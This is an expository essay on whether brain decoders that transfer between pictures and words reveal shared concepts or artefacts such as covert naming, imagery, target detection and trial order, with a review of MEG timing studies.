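A coarse attribute can explain only limited accuracy when there are many items to tell apart. If a decoder knows only which group an item belongs to and guesses within the group, it gets one item right per group on average, because a group of four gives it four tries with a 1 in 4 chance each. An attribute with two values, such as large and small, would therefore give two right out of ten. To reach six out of ten, as in the 1999 experiment with drawings, the decoder would need to tell about six groups apart. Three attributes with two values each could be enough, since they can form up to eight groups. In experiments with only two categories, a single attribute is enough to explain even high accuracy.

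### Looking for a globe

Volunteers usually perform a task during an experiment, and the task alone can make the signals match. If they press the left button for animals and the right button for tools, the signals for a picture of a cow and for the word "cow" will both include activity from preparing to move the left hand.

Detecting a target has a similar effect. When someone watches for a particular stimulus and it appears, the EEG shows a large positive wave called the P300. In *Event-related potentials as an index of similarity between words and pictures* (2005), Watson, Azizian and colleagues used drawings of five objects and their printed names, and showed all ten equally often. Volunteers silently counted how often the word "globe" appeared. In the 15 people whose data they analysed, the P300 averaged 8.31 microvolts for the word and 6.76 microvolts for the drawing of a globe, which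 nobody had to count. None of the other eight stimuli produced a prominent P300.

A decoder trained to pick out the globe among these drawings could use the P300, and it would then also pick out the word "globe". It would output the label "globe" while tracking something closer to "this is the thing I'm counting".

Watson and colleagues then asked 13 other people to count the drawing instead. The drawing produced a P300 of 10.44 microvolts, but the response to the word was only 4.84 microvolts and didn't differ from the responses to unrelated items. These volunteers could read "globe" and knew what a globe was as well as the others. With the same stimuli, whether the drawing and the word produced similar waves depended on which one people were looking for.

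The result fits covert naming fairly well. People watching for a word could ignore all the drawings, so their response to the drawn globe suggests that its name came to mind anyway. If readers automatically pictured a globe, or if the word automatically activated the same concept as the drawing, the second group would probably have shown a response to the word too. Watson and colleagues only assumed that a picture activates the sound of its name, and they call their explanation of the difference speculative. They used only one target object and compared two small groups of different people.

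Target detection is an unlikely explanation for the 1999 results. In the experiment with colours and shapes, the correct key depended on whether the two stimuli in a pair matched, not on whether either was a circle.

### Trial order and stimulus design

EEG voltages drift slowly during a session as people tire and the contact between electrode and skin changes. If an experimenter shows all the circles first and all the squares later, a decoder can separate them by the drift alone. Critics argued that this was the only reason one EEG experiment on recognising images had worked. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the experiment, reporting that drift was small in the original data and contributed little to accuracy. It attributes the critics' contrary findings to long sessions without breaks.

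Drift alone wouldn't normally produce transfer from pictures to words, because people see the two at different times. But if the items follow the same order in both parts of the session, circles may come when people are fresh and squares when they are tired. The picture and the word for a shape can also share unplanned features. A drawn line usually takes up less of the screen than a drawn triangle, and the word "line" is shorter than the word "triangle".

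Another design problem arises when researchers use a picture to tell people what to think about. Rybář, Poli and Daly (2024), in *Using data from cue presentations results in grossly overestimating semantic BCI performance*, showed volunteers pictures of animals and tools. After each picture had gone, the volunteers silently named the object or imagined its look, sound or feel. While the picture was visible, decoders could tell animals from tools with up to 71.3% accuracy. During the mental tasks, average accuracy was never significantly above chance. A researcher who included data recorded while the picture was visible could easily have mistaken the brain's response to the picture for evidence of what the person was thinking about afterward.

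EEG decoders' failure to identify the category of things people name or imagine on purpose is weaker evidence against covert naming than it seems, though it gives some reason to doubt that spontaneous naming or imagery could produce a match. Things in the same category don't necessarily have similar-sounding names. *Cortical time-course of evidence accumulation during semantic processing* gives the example of "cat" and "dog", which are close in meaning but sound quite different. People also vary in how soon after the cue they start naming or imagining, which makes it harder to line up brain activity across trials. Covert naming of a picture probably starts at a more regular time after the picture appears.

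### Unequal directions and failed transfers

In the three-channel example, training on pictures and training on words give the same score. In real experiments the scores often differ, and researchers have drawn conclusions about the brain from the difference. Eger and colleagues found that a decoder trained on written digits could recognise numbers of dots, but one trained on dots could not recognise digits. They took this as support for a theory in which only some of the neurons that respond to numbers of dots also respond to digits.

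van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated fMRI data to see how little it takes to produce such a difference. They gave two sets of trials exactly the same underlying pattern and added more noise to one of them. Training on the noisy set and testing on the clean one worked better than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the noise levels were very different. The likely reason is that noise partly averages out over the training trials, while the decoder has to classify every test trial on its own.

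This could explain why Shinkareva's decoder did better when trained on words and tested on pictures, if the responses to pictures were cleaner. It fits less well with the bilingual experiment by Buchweitz and colleagues, in which training on the volunteers' native Portuguese worked slightly better than training on English. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on the stronger representation may work better, the opposite of what the simulation predicts. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also found unequal results with equal noise when the informative voxels in one set were a subset of those in the other, so Eger's theory remains possible. Timing also differed in the MEG experiment *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures*, where the match began at 150 milliseconds with training on words and at 225 with training on pictures.

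The choice of channels matters too. Suppose that a drawing and a word share a concept, but the drawing activates the image channel three times as strongly as the concept channel. The patterns are then (3, 0, 1) for the drawing and (0, 1, 1) for the word. If a researcher keeps only the channel that best separates the drawings, which is the image channel, the word scores 0. With all three channels, the weights are (6, 0, 2) and the word scores 2. Kaplan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing voxels that respond to both kinds of stimulus, preferably using separate recordings.

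Something like this may have happened in the rock-paper-scissors experiment, where Dinstein and colleagues found no transfer between making and watching hand movements. Oosterhof and colleagues later found transfer between performed and observed actions in the same part of the parietal cortex. Kaplan and colleagues think a better way of selecting voxels may have made the difference.

A decoder can also fail because one kind of stimulus shifts all its scores. If every printed word adds 3 to the score, "circle" gets 5 and "square" gets 1. Both are above zero, so the decoder always answers "circle" and is right half the time, even though the difference between the two words is intact. Centring the scores separately for pictures and words would solve this. The shared activity may also come later for pictures than for words, in which case a decoder that compares the same moment in both will miss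 it. And a decoder that barely works within pictures or within words can't be expected to work across the two.

In *From photos to sketches*, a decoder trained to distinguish natural from manmade things in drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs worked on neither drawings nor sketches. The volunteers presumably had the same concepts for things in photographs and things in drawings, so a decoder's failure to transfer can be weak evidence that the concepts differ.

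### Is a shared concept the simplest explanation?

One might object that most of these alternatives are unnecessary. People who see a dog and people who read "dog" both think of dogs, and this shared concept explains the match in one step. Covert naming and imagery need an extra step that nobody observed.

But it isn't clear that the shared concept is the simpler explanation. In the three-channel example, it needs all three channels to contribute to the signal, while covert naming and imagery need only two. Independent evidence also supports the extra step in covert naming, since people look at the buoy after seeing the boy. People obviously have the concept, but the objection takes for granted that it produces the part of the signal that the decoder uses.

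*Seeing for speaking* reports an experiment that shows the risk of stopping at the simplest explanation. People briefly saw a picture of an action and then read a verb aloud. They were faster when the verb matched the action, and the simplest explanation seemed to be a shared concept. But they were slower when the verb only sounded like the action's name, which could happen only if the picture had brought that name to mind. This slowing was small but statistically significant, and the experiment would have missed it without the similar-sounding verbs.

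The result doesn't refute the shared concept. On most accounts of naming, people reach the name of a picture through its concept, so both would be active. A volunteer might well think of the concept, say the name silently and picture the thing. If all three channels read 1 for both the drawing and the word, the score rises to 6, so a stronger match isn't evidence for any one of them. Simplicity isn't a reason to choose one of these explanations over the others, because they can all be true together and they predict different results once researchers change the stimuli or the task.

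### What each explanation predicts

Timing is only a rough test of whether people are silently naming a picture. According to a standard timetable in *Overt Word Reading and Visual Object Naming in Adults with Dyslexia*, people who name a picture select the word 150 to 275 milliseconds after the picture appears and prepare its sound between 275 and 400 milliseconds. A match at 150 milliseconds would then be too early to reflect the sound of the name. But *Early Parallel Activation of Semantics and Phonology in Picture Naming* found effects of the word's form in MEG signals at about 150 milliseconds. An early match therefore doesn't rule out covert naming, at least in people who are prepared to name what they see.

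It is more useful to compare when the matching activity appears for pictures and for words. People take longer to name a picture than to read the corresponding word aloud, as *“When” Does Picture Naming Take Longer Than Word Reading?* confirms, so if the match comes from the name, the activity should appear later for pictures. If the match comes from imagery, the activity should appear later for words, because the reader has to recognise the word before picturing anything.

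| Explanation | Timing | Task | Language | Imagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared concept | after recognition of the picture or word | stronger when the task requires meaning; survives when people can't silently name things | the same for synonyms and translations | no difference between people with vivid imagery and people with none |
| covert naming | later for pictures than for printed words | weaker when people repeat an irrelevant word to themselves | follows the sound of the name, in whichever language the viewer uses | no difference |
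| imagery set off by the word | later for words than for pictures | stronger when people try to picture things | the same for translations; weak for words that are hard to picture | stronger with vivid imagery, absent in people who form no images |
| co-activation without a common code | later for whichever stimulus has to set off the other representation | changes with the associations that the task encourages | stronger for familiar words with strong associations | matters only if the associated item is an image |
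| coarse attribute | depends on the attribute | stronger when the task draws attention to the attribute | the same for translations; different items with the same attribute are hard to tell apart | matters only if readers have to picture the attribute |
| decision, response or target detection | close to the decision or key press; about 375 to 525 ms for the P300 in the globe experiment | changes when the target or the keys change | follows whatever the instructions define as the target | no difference, unless the task involves imagery |
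| trial order or stimulus design | drift can produce a match even before the stimulus appears | remains when the task changes; drift effects disappear with random order | follows the order of the trials or features such as word length | no difference |

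## Does decoding show what the brain itself represents?

Ritchie and colleagues argue that what they call the "decoder's dictum" is false. The dictum holds that if a decoder can extract some information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They object that a decoder can extract information that the brain doesn't use. Suppose that researchers had ruled out every explanation but one, and were sure that their decoder tracked something about the concept of a circle. They would still be relying on the dictum if they concluded from this that the brain activity represents the concept.

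### Why decoding might reveal representations

Researchers rarely explain why they trust the dictum, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning. It starts with two claims few people would dispute. If a decoder can tell circle trials from square trials, the recordings contain information about the shape. And if the brain represents shapes in a code, there must be some way to decode it, or it wouldn't be a code.

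These claims don't yet support the dictum, because even if decoders could find everything the brain represents, they might also find things it doesn't. The argument therefore needs a view of what representation is. On the view that Ritchie and colleagues attribute to many neuroscientists, a brain state represents circles if circles reliably cause it and it carries this information in a format that other parts of the brain can use. The format matters because the retina already contains all the visual information the brain has to work with. Later stages of vision rearrange that information so that other neurons can use it.

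The last claim is that a linear decoder reads a code much as the brain does. In a simple model, a neuron weights the signals it receives from many other neurons, adds them up and fires if the total is high enough. A linear decoder also computes a weighted sum, so information it can find should be available to a neuron too.

Some information is inaccessible to both. For example, two neurons might each be active (1) or silent (0), with both in the same state when someone sees a circle and in different states when the person sees a square. Together they identify the shape perfectly, but no score of the form s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b can separate the two shapes. To separate them, the score would have to be positive for circles and negative for squares, or the reverse, so the sum of the two circle scores and the sum of the two square scores would have opposite signs. This is impossible because the scores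 for the circle patterns (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for the square patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A nonlinear decoder that can also multiply x₁ by x₂ solves this easily. But the decoder may be performing a computation that the brain never does, so many researchers wouldn't accept its success as evidence of representation. They trust linear decoders because these seem too simple to perform such computations.

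### What linear decoders pick up

Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder can resemble a neuron and still be "greedy", meaning it uses any difference that helps separate the conditions. Even in the primary visual cortex (V1), which researchers understand well, it is unclear what decoders use. V1 neurons that prefer the same angle of line sit together in columns. Decoders can use fMRI to identify the angle of the stripes someone is looking at, although the voxels are too coarse to show the columns directly. Perhaps each voxel contains slightly more neurons for some angles than for others, and the decoder combines these small biases. It could also use a larger-scale bias in the way V1 maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the striped patch.

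The dictum leads to the correct conclusion that V1 represents the angle of lines, but only by luck if the decoder relies on the edges of the patch.

Motion is a more worrying case. Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI with 86% accuracy in V1 but only 65% in V5/MT+, even though V5/MT+ is specialised for motion. Most of its neurons are sensitive to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Wang and colleagues later found a bias in V1's responses that varies with direction and is absent in V5/MT+. This bias would explain the difference in accuracy.

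A decoder can also miss information that neurons carry. Dubois and colleagues studied the face patches of macaques, brain areas with many neurons that respond to faces. In the patches towards the front of the brain, single neurons carried clear information about whose face the monkey was seeing. A decoder could not identify the face from fMRI of the same patches, although fMRI revealed which way a face was turned. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, estimate that a voxel 3 millimetres across contains about 630,000 neurons. If half of them respond to one face and half to another, the voxel's total activity can be the same for both faces.

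Both examples show that decoding accuracy depends on how neurons are arranged inside a voxel, which may have little to do with what the area represents. Neither is a direct counterexample to the dictum, though. V1 also has neurons sensitive to motion, so decoding motion there isn't a false positive, and the face patches show only that failing to decode information is weak evidence that it is absent.

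The retina is a clearer example of how successful decoding can mislead. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out that one photograph of a cat and one of a dog must produce different patterns in the retina. A linear decoder trained on responses to these two photographs should correctly label new responses to them as "cat" or "dog", but this would not show that the retina represents cats and dogs as kinds of animal.

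A decoder's weights don't reliably show which voxels carry the signal, either. Suppose voxel 1 records the signal plus some noise, and voxel 2 records only the same noise. Subtracting voxel 2 from voxel 1 leaves just the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. A researcher who took a large weight as evidence that a voxel carries the signal would be wrong about voxel 2.

The comparison between a decoder and a neuron is even weaker for EEG. The method that Suppes and colleagues used in 1999 is in fact linear when it chooses between two items. For a circle prototype p and a square prototype q, the difference between the two values of D is

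Σ (x(t) − p(t))² − Σ (x(t) − q(t))² = Σ (p(t)² − q(t)²) − 2 Σ x(t)(p(t) − q(t)).

The squares of x cancel, leaving a constant and a weighted sum of the recorded voltages. But neurons inside the brain don't receive the voltage at the scalp. To compute this sum for the first group's pictures and the printed names, a neuron would also need to keep track of about half a second of the voltage. The method's linearity is therefore no evidence that a neuron could read the information the same way.

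### Would better results rescue the dictum?

Some neuroscientists are careful not to infer what a brain area represents just from decoding its signals. Williams and colleagues, for example, showed people objects away from the centre of their gaze and decoded the objects' shape from the part of V1 that handles the centre. They took this as evidence that later visual areas send signals back to V1, which is a claim about how information travels. But Ritchie and colleagues quote influential articles and reviews that treat decoding as a way to find out what a brain area represents. Suppes and his co-authors reasoned similarly when they concluded from classification rates that brain waves are representations of words.

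The motion results count against another defence of the dictum, which would restrict it to the areas where decoding works best. Ranking areas by decoding accuracy would make V1 the brain's motion specialist, ahead of V5/MT+.

A more promising test is whether the decoded information predicts what people do. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, people judged shapes in an fMRI scanner. A decoder could identify the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to whole objects. Decoding from the lateral occipital complex succeeded only when people answered correctly, whereas accuracy in the early areas didn't depend on whether they did. People's answers therefore probably depended on the lateral occipital complex. A 2018 experiment by Grootswagers and colleagues had a similar result, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability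 Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), a paper that applies the distinction to artificial neural networks. The category of an object could be decoded from much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised it.

Ritchie and colleagues still don't think predicting behaviour is enough to show what a brain area represents. In one experiment, activity in V1 predicted whether people were experiencing a visual illusion. Ritchie and colleagues think V1 influenced later areas that determined what people reported, without representing what they reported. An area can also carry information that merely correlates with the information people act on.

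### Distances and reaction times

Ritchie and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between patterns of activity as well as checking whether a decoder labels them correctly. If two pictures produce similar patterns, people should also judge them to be similar. Sha and colleagues tested this with pictures of animals and objects. In the brain areas whose patterns agreed with people's similarity ratings, the patterns formed a gradual scale from more to less animate, with no sharp division between living and non-living things. A decoder trained only to separate the two categories could have missed this scale.

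Distances can also predict how quickly people respond. For a linear decoder with two inputs, the distance between a recording and the dividing line is

d = |s| / √(w₁² + w₂²).

With weights of 3 and 4, the square root is 5, so a picture of a parrot that scores 10 is 2 units from the line and a picture of a starfish that scores 2.5 is half a unit away. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, can be extended to predict that people decide faster when the evidence is further from the line. They should therefore be faster to recognise the parrot as an animal than to recognise the starfish as one. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this relationship in both fMRI and MEG experiments.

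This is better evidence than accuracy, because nobody trained the decoder to predict reaction times. Ritchie and colleagues think it implausible that information in a format the brain can't use would predict them so well, though they don't claim that these experiments settle what the brain represents. I think they dismiss the possibility too quickly. A high-contrast photograph may well produce both a more distinctive pattern in the retina and a faster answer. The distance would then predict reaction times even though the retina doesn't represent the category, so researchers would need to keep the pictures' clarity constant.

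Ritchie and colleagues don't ask whether their method could separate a word from a concept, and I doubt that reaction times alone would do so. If people are faster both to name a dog and to recognise it as an animal than they are with an aardvark, a distance that predicts one reaction time will tend to predict the other. Similarity judgements are more useful because researchers can ask about different kinds of similarity, such as whether two names sound alike or two things are alike in kind. If the pattern for a picture of a dog is closer to the pattern for a wolf than to the pattern for fog, which rhymes with "dog", this favours the concept over the sound of the name. But wolves also look like dogs, so the result would fit a perceptual image just as well. Representational similarity analysis makes such comparisons across many items.

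### Living things, small things and teddy bears

Gessell and colleagues add objections that would remain even if decoding were very accurate. They imagine a neuroscientist who trains a decoder to separate living from non-living things, using pictures in which all the living things are small and all the others large. Another neuroscientist then relabels the same recordings by size and trains an equally accurate decoder, so the same patterns now seem to represent size instead.

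They compare this to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can test whether the word means "white" or "food" by seeing whether the speaker also uses it for other white things or other food. But no such test can distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit parts", because wherever one is present, so is the other.

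The case of small living things is easier to solve, since an experimenter can separate size from being alive by adding a cow and a teaspoon. Gessell and colleagues accept this but reply that some other overlap between properties may always go unnoticed. That is true of almost any experiment, and they admit that their objections probably extend to other brain-imaging methods.

Gessell and colleagues also doubt that a decoder can show when the brain has made a mistake. If the decoder labels a cow "non-living", perhaps the person failed to recognise the cow, or perhaps the decoder is tracking size and correctly classed the cow as large. A reviewer suggested looking at trials where people answer wrongly. If someone calls a dog a cat and their brain activity looks like the usual pattern for cats, the decoder is probably tracking more than the picture. Gessell and colleagues are sceptical, partly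 because people also make errors when they are tired or press the wrong button. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the decoder tracks the word or the concept, because someone who mistakes a dog for a cat probably also thinks of the name "cat".

Another problem is that a decoder learns only what distinguishes its categories. For example, each item might be described by three features: how friendly it is, whether it is living and whether it is furry. A friendly dog is then (1, 1, 1) and an aloof cat is (−1, 1, 1). Subtracting the cat's values from the dog's gives the weights (2, 0, 0), so the decoder gives no weight to whether an item is living or furry.

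| Item | Friendly, living, furry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| cat | (−1, 1, 1) | −2 |
| friendly-looking teddy bear | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| rabbit | (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| brick | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The teddy bear gets the same score as the dog. The rabbit and the brick both score zero, though the rabbit has much in common with both animals and the brick has nothing in common with either. In a memory experiment, a score near zero could likewise mean that someone remembered both items or neither. Researchers often add a neutral category to tell these cases apart, though they may not know which features the decoder uses to recognise that category.

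### Carrying information and using it

Kriegeskorte and Douglas view decoding more favourably. They argue that if a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron that receives enough of the same activity could read the information in one step. Once a decoder that tells cats from dogs works on new animals, they suggest testing it with artificial images to find out whether it depends on the ears or the eyes. If a decoder predicts people's responses, including their errors and reaction times, they would accept it as a rough model of how the brain produces those responses. They agree with Ritchie and colleagues that a single success is weak evidence about how the brain works. The main difference is that Ritchie and colleagues want evidence that the brain does read the information, while Kriegeskorte and Douglas give more weight to whether a neuron could.

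Part of the dispute is about the word "represent". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three ways in which researchers use it. An internal state may count as representing something if it carries information about it, if that information is useful or in a usable format, or if the system uses that information. They classify linear decoding as a test of usability. If carrying information is enough, a V1 neuron that responds to an edge can represent the edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once. A signal that distinguishes circles from squares could then represent the word, the concept and the image together, and it would make no sense to ask which one it really represents.

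Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives a stricter answer, that a brain state represents only what later parts of the same brain can decode from it. He uses the example of Chang and Tsao's experiment on face-sensitive neurons in macaques. They described each face by 25 measures of shape and 25 of appearance, such as skin texture. Some neurons responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, although all combined their inputs in the same mathematical way. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces accurately from about 200 neurons. But the idea that the monkey's brain decodes these neurons as the researchers did is still a hypothesis, as Heemskerk acknowledges. His rule excludes information that only an experimenter can extract, but to apply it to the circle, we would need to know which later areas decode the signal and how.

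Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, treat decoding accuracy as a measure of sensitivity, which is how much of the uncertainty about a feature the brain activity removes. They warn that a response to colour can look like a response to ripeness if all the ripe apples in an experiment are red. To check, researchers can measure the sensitivity to ripeness among apples of the same colour. For a feature s, a brain response r and a rival feature n, this conditional sensitivity is

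I(s; r | n) / H(s | n).

The denominator is the uncertainty about s that remains when n is known, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the brain response removes. Now let s be the concept and n the name. In the circle experiment, anyone who knows the name also knows the concept, so no uncertainty remains and the formula gives 0/0. If the name is "bat", used equally often for the animal and for the stick that hits a ball, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the fraction can be measured.

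Pohl and colleagues also say that a response to a feature is "great evidence" of representation if it stays the same across different senses. But a response could also stay the same across pictures and spoken names because people silently name the pictures.

They argue that the best way to show that the brain uses information is to change brain activity directly while keeping the stimulus and task the same. Electrically stimulating neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of monkeys shifted the animals' reports of motion towards the direction those neurons preferred. Suppressing V5 with magnetic pulses impaired people's perception of motion. These experiments give strong evidence that V5/MT+ contributes to seeing motion, despite its lower decoding accuracy.

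Similar evidence exists for reading. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review, describes recordings from inside the skull in the left fusiform cortex, on the underside of the brain. Early activity there reflected similarities in spelling, and later activity was specific to individual words. Electrically stimulating these sites impaired people's perception of words or letters, as did surgically removing tissue in one patient. To show that such activity carries the word and not the concept, researchers would also need to test whether these people could still recognise a picture of a dog and still knew that dogs bark.

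## Can timing and rival models separate word, concept and image?

Researchers can rarely stimulate neurons directly in healthy volunteers, so in experiments on pictures and words they mostly test the rival explanations by looking at when the matching activity appears and which items produce similar activity.

### Training at one moment and testing at another

A decoder that compares pictures and words only at the same moment after each is presented misses any match that comes later for one than for the other. To find such matches, researchers use temporal generalization, training a separate decoder for each moment after the word and testing each one at every moment after the picture. The results form a grid, with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time.

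Suppose the brain distinguishes animals from tools in two stages, A and B, with a different pattern of activity in each. After a picture, stage A comes at 200 milliseconds and stage B at 300. After a word, each stage comes 100 milliseconds later.

| Decoder trained on words at | Pictures at 200 ms | Pictures at 300 ms | Pictures at 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | chance | chance | chance |
| 300 ms | above chance (A) | chance | chance |
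| 400 ms | chance | above chance (B) | chance |

The three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right compare the same moment, and all are at chance. The matches lie just below this diagonal, which shows that words lag behind pictures by 100 milliseconds. If stage A lasted from 200 to 400 milliseconds after a picture, the decoder trained on words at 300 milliseconds would work in all three columns. A narrow band of matches therefore suggests activity that keeps changing, and a wide block suggests activity that persists.

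The grid can test the predictions that silent naming delays the match for pictures and that imagery delays the match for words, but the grid doesn't show what A and B represent.

### Naming pictures and reading words aloud

In *The Temporal Evolution of Modality-Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories*, Dirani and Pylkkänen (2022) used this method on MEG recordings of 24 people who named pictures and read words aloud. Each of 25 animals and 25 tools appeared ten times as a picture and ten times as a word. On average, the animal and tool names were about equally long and common.

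A decoder trained and tested on pictures could tell animals from tools after 75 milliseconds, and its accuracy peaked at 81%. For words, decoding started at 95 milliseconds and peaked at 62%. A decoder trained on pictures and tested on words, or the reverse, worked only from about 150 milliseconds, and its best accuracy was 57% in both directions, compared with 50% for guessing. The journal version, *The time course of cross-modal representations of conceptual categories* (2023), reports shared category information from 150 to about 450 milliseconds.

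These times are approximate. Dirani and Pylkkänen used a cluster test, which adds up the evidence over neighbouring cells of the grid and checks whether chance would produce such a large cluster. The p-value applies to the whole cluster, not to its edge at 150 milliseconds. An early conference abstract about the same experiment, *Modality Independent Representations of Conceptual Categories in Picture Naming and Word Reading*, gives 125 milliseconds for pictures, and the preprint has the match ending at 500 milliseconds instead of 450.

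Brain activity for pictures and words first matched at the same time after each appeared. Later, activity from 150 to 400 milliseconds after a word matched activity from 300 to 550 milliseconds after a picture. We would expect this later match if people were naming the pictures, and Dirani and Pylkkänen also suggest that slower retrieval of the name may explain the delay for pictures.

Another decoder was trained to separate items with common names from items with rare names. This distinction also transferred between words and pictures, from 100 to 300 milliseconds after a word and from 400 to 500 milliseconds after a picture. So in this experiment, something connected with the words themselves probably did match across the two, and again it came later for pictures.

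To check that individual names weren't responsible for the category result, Dirani and Pylkkänen averaged random sets of ten trials from the same category. Averaging over a bear, a cat and several other animals removes the sound of any one name. The results were similar, but when the decoder was trained on words, the early, simultaneous part of the match was no longer significant.

Averaging doesn't remove every effect of the names, though. Suppose that at one sensor the words "bear", "cat" and "dog" produce readings of 3, 1 and 2, while "pen", "saw" and "axe" produce 1, 0 and 2. Averages over many animal trials will be close to 2, and averages over many tool trials close to 1. If people name the pictures, the averages for pictures will differ in the same way, and the decoder will transfer even if the brain has no common code for "animal". Matching the names for length and frequency reduces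 this difference, but two lists of 25 names are unlikely to produce exactly the same average response.

Dirani and Pylkkänen also conclude that people reach a picture's category before its name, and that the order is reversed for words. For pictures, category decoding began at 75 milliseconds and frequency decoding at 115. For words, frequency decoding began at 80 milliseconds and category decoding at 95. But they think the category signal from pictures before 150 milliseconds mostly reflects how animals and tools look. The category information that pictures share with words began at about 150 milliseconds, later than frequency decoding for pictures. The claim that category comes first for pictures therefore depends on counting an early visual difference as recognition of the category.

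The figure of 115 milliseconds for frequency is also doubtful, because the standard timetables of picture naming place name selection later. The decoder may have picked up something that goes along with a common name, such as the familiarity of the object.

A decoder that transfers between pictures and words can still rely on visual features. In one of their additional results, a decoder for the number of edges in a stimulus also transferred, at about 80 to 125 milliseconds. Detailed pictures and long words both put more lines on the screen, which may be enough to produce this transfer.

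The biggest weakness is the order of the trials. Volunteers saw animals and tools in separate blocks, with pictures and words mixed at random within each block. After a few trials in an animal block, they would have known that the next item would be an animal. This expectation, or any slow drift in the recording, could make the signals for pictures and words in the same block match. Averaging random trials from one category removes neither effect. Drift alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have produced a match during the first 150 milliseconds. But expecting an animal could still change how the brain responds when one appears.

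### Random order, with questions that link pictures and words

Bezsudnova and colleagues randomised the order of the categories in *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures*. Their 31 volunteers saw 48 objects in alternating blocks of words and pictures, and the decoders had to distinguish big objects from small ones and mobile objects from still ones. The researchers left out a third distinction because decoders couldn't separate natural from man-made objects within the word trials.

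The match began 150 milliseconds after a picture and 225 milliseconds after a word, and it ended at 430 milliseconds in both cases. The analysis of each time point included the 25 milliseconds of signal before and after it, so the real onsets could be slightly later. Bezsudnova and colleagues report that decoding within pictures and within words started nearly 70 milliseconds later than in the naming experiment. They suspect that presenting the categories in blocks in the naming experiment had helped people extract the category faster.

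Bezsudnova and colleagues' own design has a different problem. On about one trial in five, volunteers had to identify what they had just seen from two options, which were always in the other form. After a picture of a book, for example, they might have to choose between two words, and after the word "book", between two pictures. This encouraged them to name pictures silently and to imagine the objects they read about. The researchers acknowledge that the task promotes activation across the two forms.

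Every object also appeared in the training and test data. Even though the label was only "big" or "small", a decoder could have learned the responses to 48 names and recognised them when people silently named the pictures. Training on the words for half of the objects and testing on the pictures of the other half would make this much harder.

Bezsudnova and colleagues take the left-sided pattern of the most informative sensors as confirmation that language was involved, and attribute it to the task. The timing fits naming less well, because the match started 75 milliseconds earlier for pictures than for words.

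Other experiments found no transfer. Bezsudnova and colleagues mention one by Iamshchinina and colleagues, in which people compared each item with the previous one, and another by Giari and colleagues, in which people rated objects against a broader category. Bezsudnova's group suggests that these tasks didn't make people process the meaning deeply enough. That is possible, but a match that depends on a task linking pictures with words is weaker evidence that both automatically evoke the same concept.

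### Famous people and places

Leonardelli, Fait and Fairhall (2019), in *Temporal dynamics of access to amodal representations of category-level conceptual information*, used 60 famous people and 60 famous places. They analysed data from 14 of their volunteers, who read all the names before seeing any pictures, so they couldn't have been remembering the experimenters' pictures while reading. In some blocks the volunteers judged whether each item was a person or a place, and in others whether it was Italian or foreign. In the second task, the correct button didn't depend on whether the item was a person or a place. The strength of the match didn't differ significantly between the tasks, which counts against the button press as an explanation.

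One study found three separate periods when pictures and names shared brain activity. The first came 110 to 160 milliseconds after a picture and 195 to 355 milliseconds after a name. In the other two, the shared activity came about 65 milliseconds later for names than for pictures.

Leonardelli and colleagues consider even the first period conceptual, because the written names of people and places don't look systematically different. This rules out the look of the letters as an explanation, but readers who know Hillary Clinton's face could still picture it, and activity 110 milliseconds after a photograph appears might just be a visual response to faces. Some of the most informative sensors in this period were towards the back right of the head, and Leonardelli and colleagues themselves say that the names may have activated perceptual areas.

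### Which comes later?

*MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations* (2023) describes a second experiment by Dirani and Pylkkänen, in which 25 people saw 16 things as pictures and as words and judged whether each was animate. This time the decoder had to identify the individual item. A decoder trained on words worked on pictures from about 250 to 600 milliseconds after an item appeared. Some of the activity from 100 to 300 milliseconds after a picture also matched activity from 400 to 600 milliseconds after a word.

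In the most recent experiment, 25 people learned sequences of words and sequences of images from six categories, including shapes and colours. Piron, Desbordes and colleagues (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Late emergence of cross-modal semantic generalization between words and images*, that decoding transferred between words and images in both directions for every category, but only after about 500 milliseconds. They conclude that pictures and words don't automatically lead to a common code and that the late match probably depends on the task. People memorising a sequence have good reason to repeat the names to themselves or picture the items, and half a second is long enough to do either.

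The table compares the times at which the activity matched. It leaves out the simultaneous matches in the two experiments by Dirani and Pylkkänen.

| Experiment | What people did | After a picture | After a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirani and Pylkkänen, animals and tools | said the name aloud | 300–550 ms | 150–400 ms |
| Leonardelli and colleagues | judged category or nationality | 110–160, 255–415 and 490–575 ms | 195–355, 305–460 and 555–675 ms |
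| Bezsudnova and colleagues | sometimes matched pictures to words | 150–430 ms | 225–430 ms |
| Dirani and Pylkkänen, 16 items | judged whether the thing was animate | 100–300 ms | 400–600 ms |
| Piron and colleagues | learned sequences | about 500 ms | about 600 ms |

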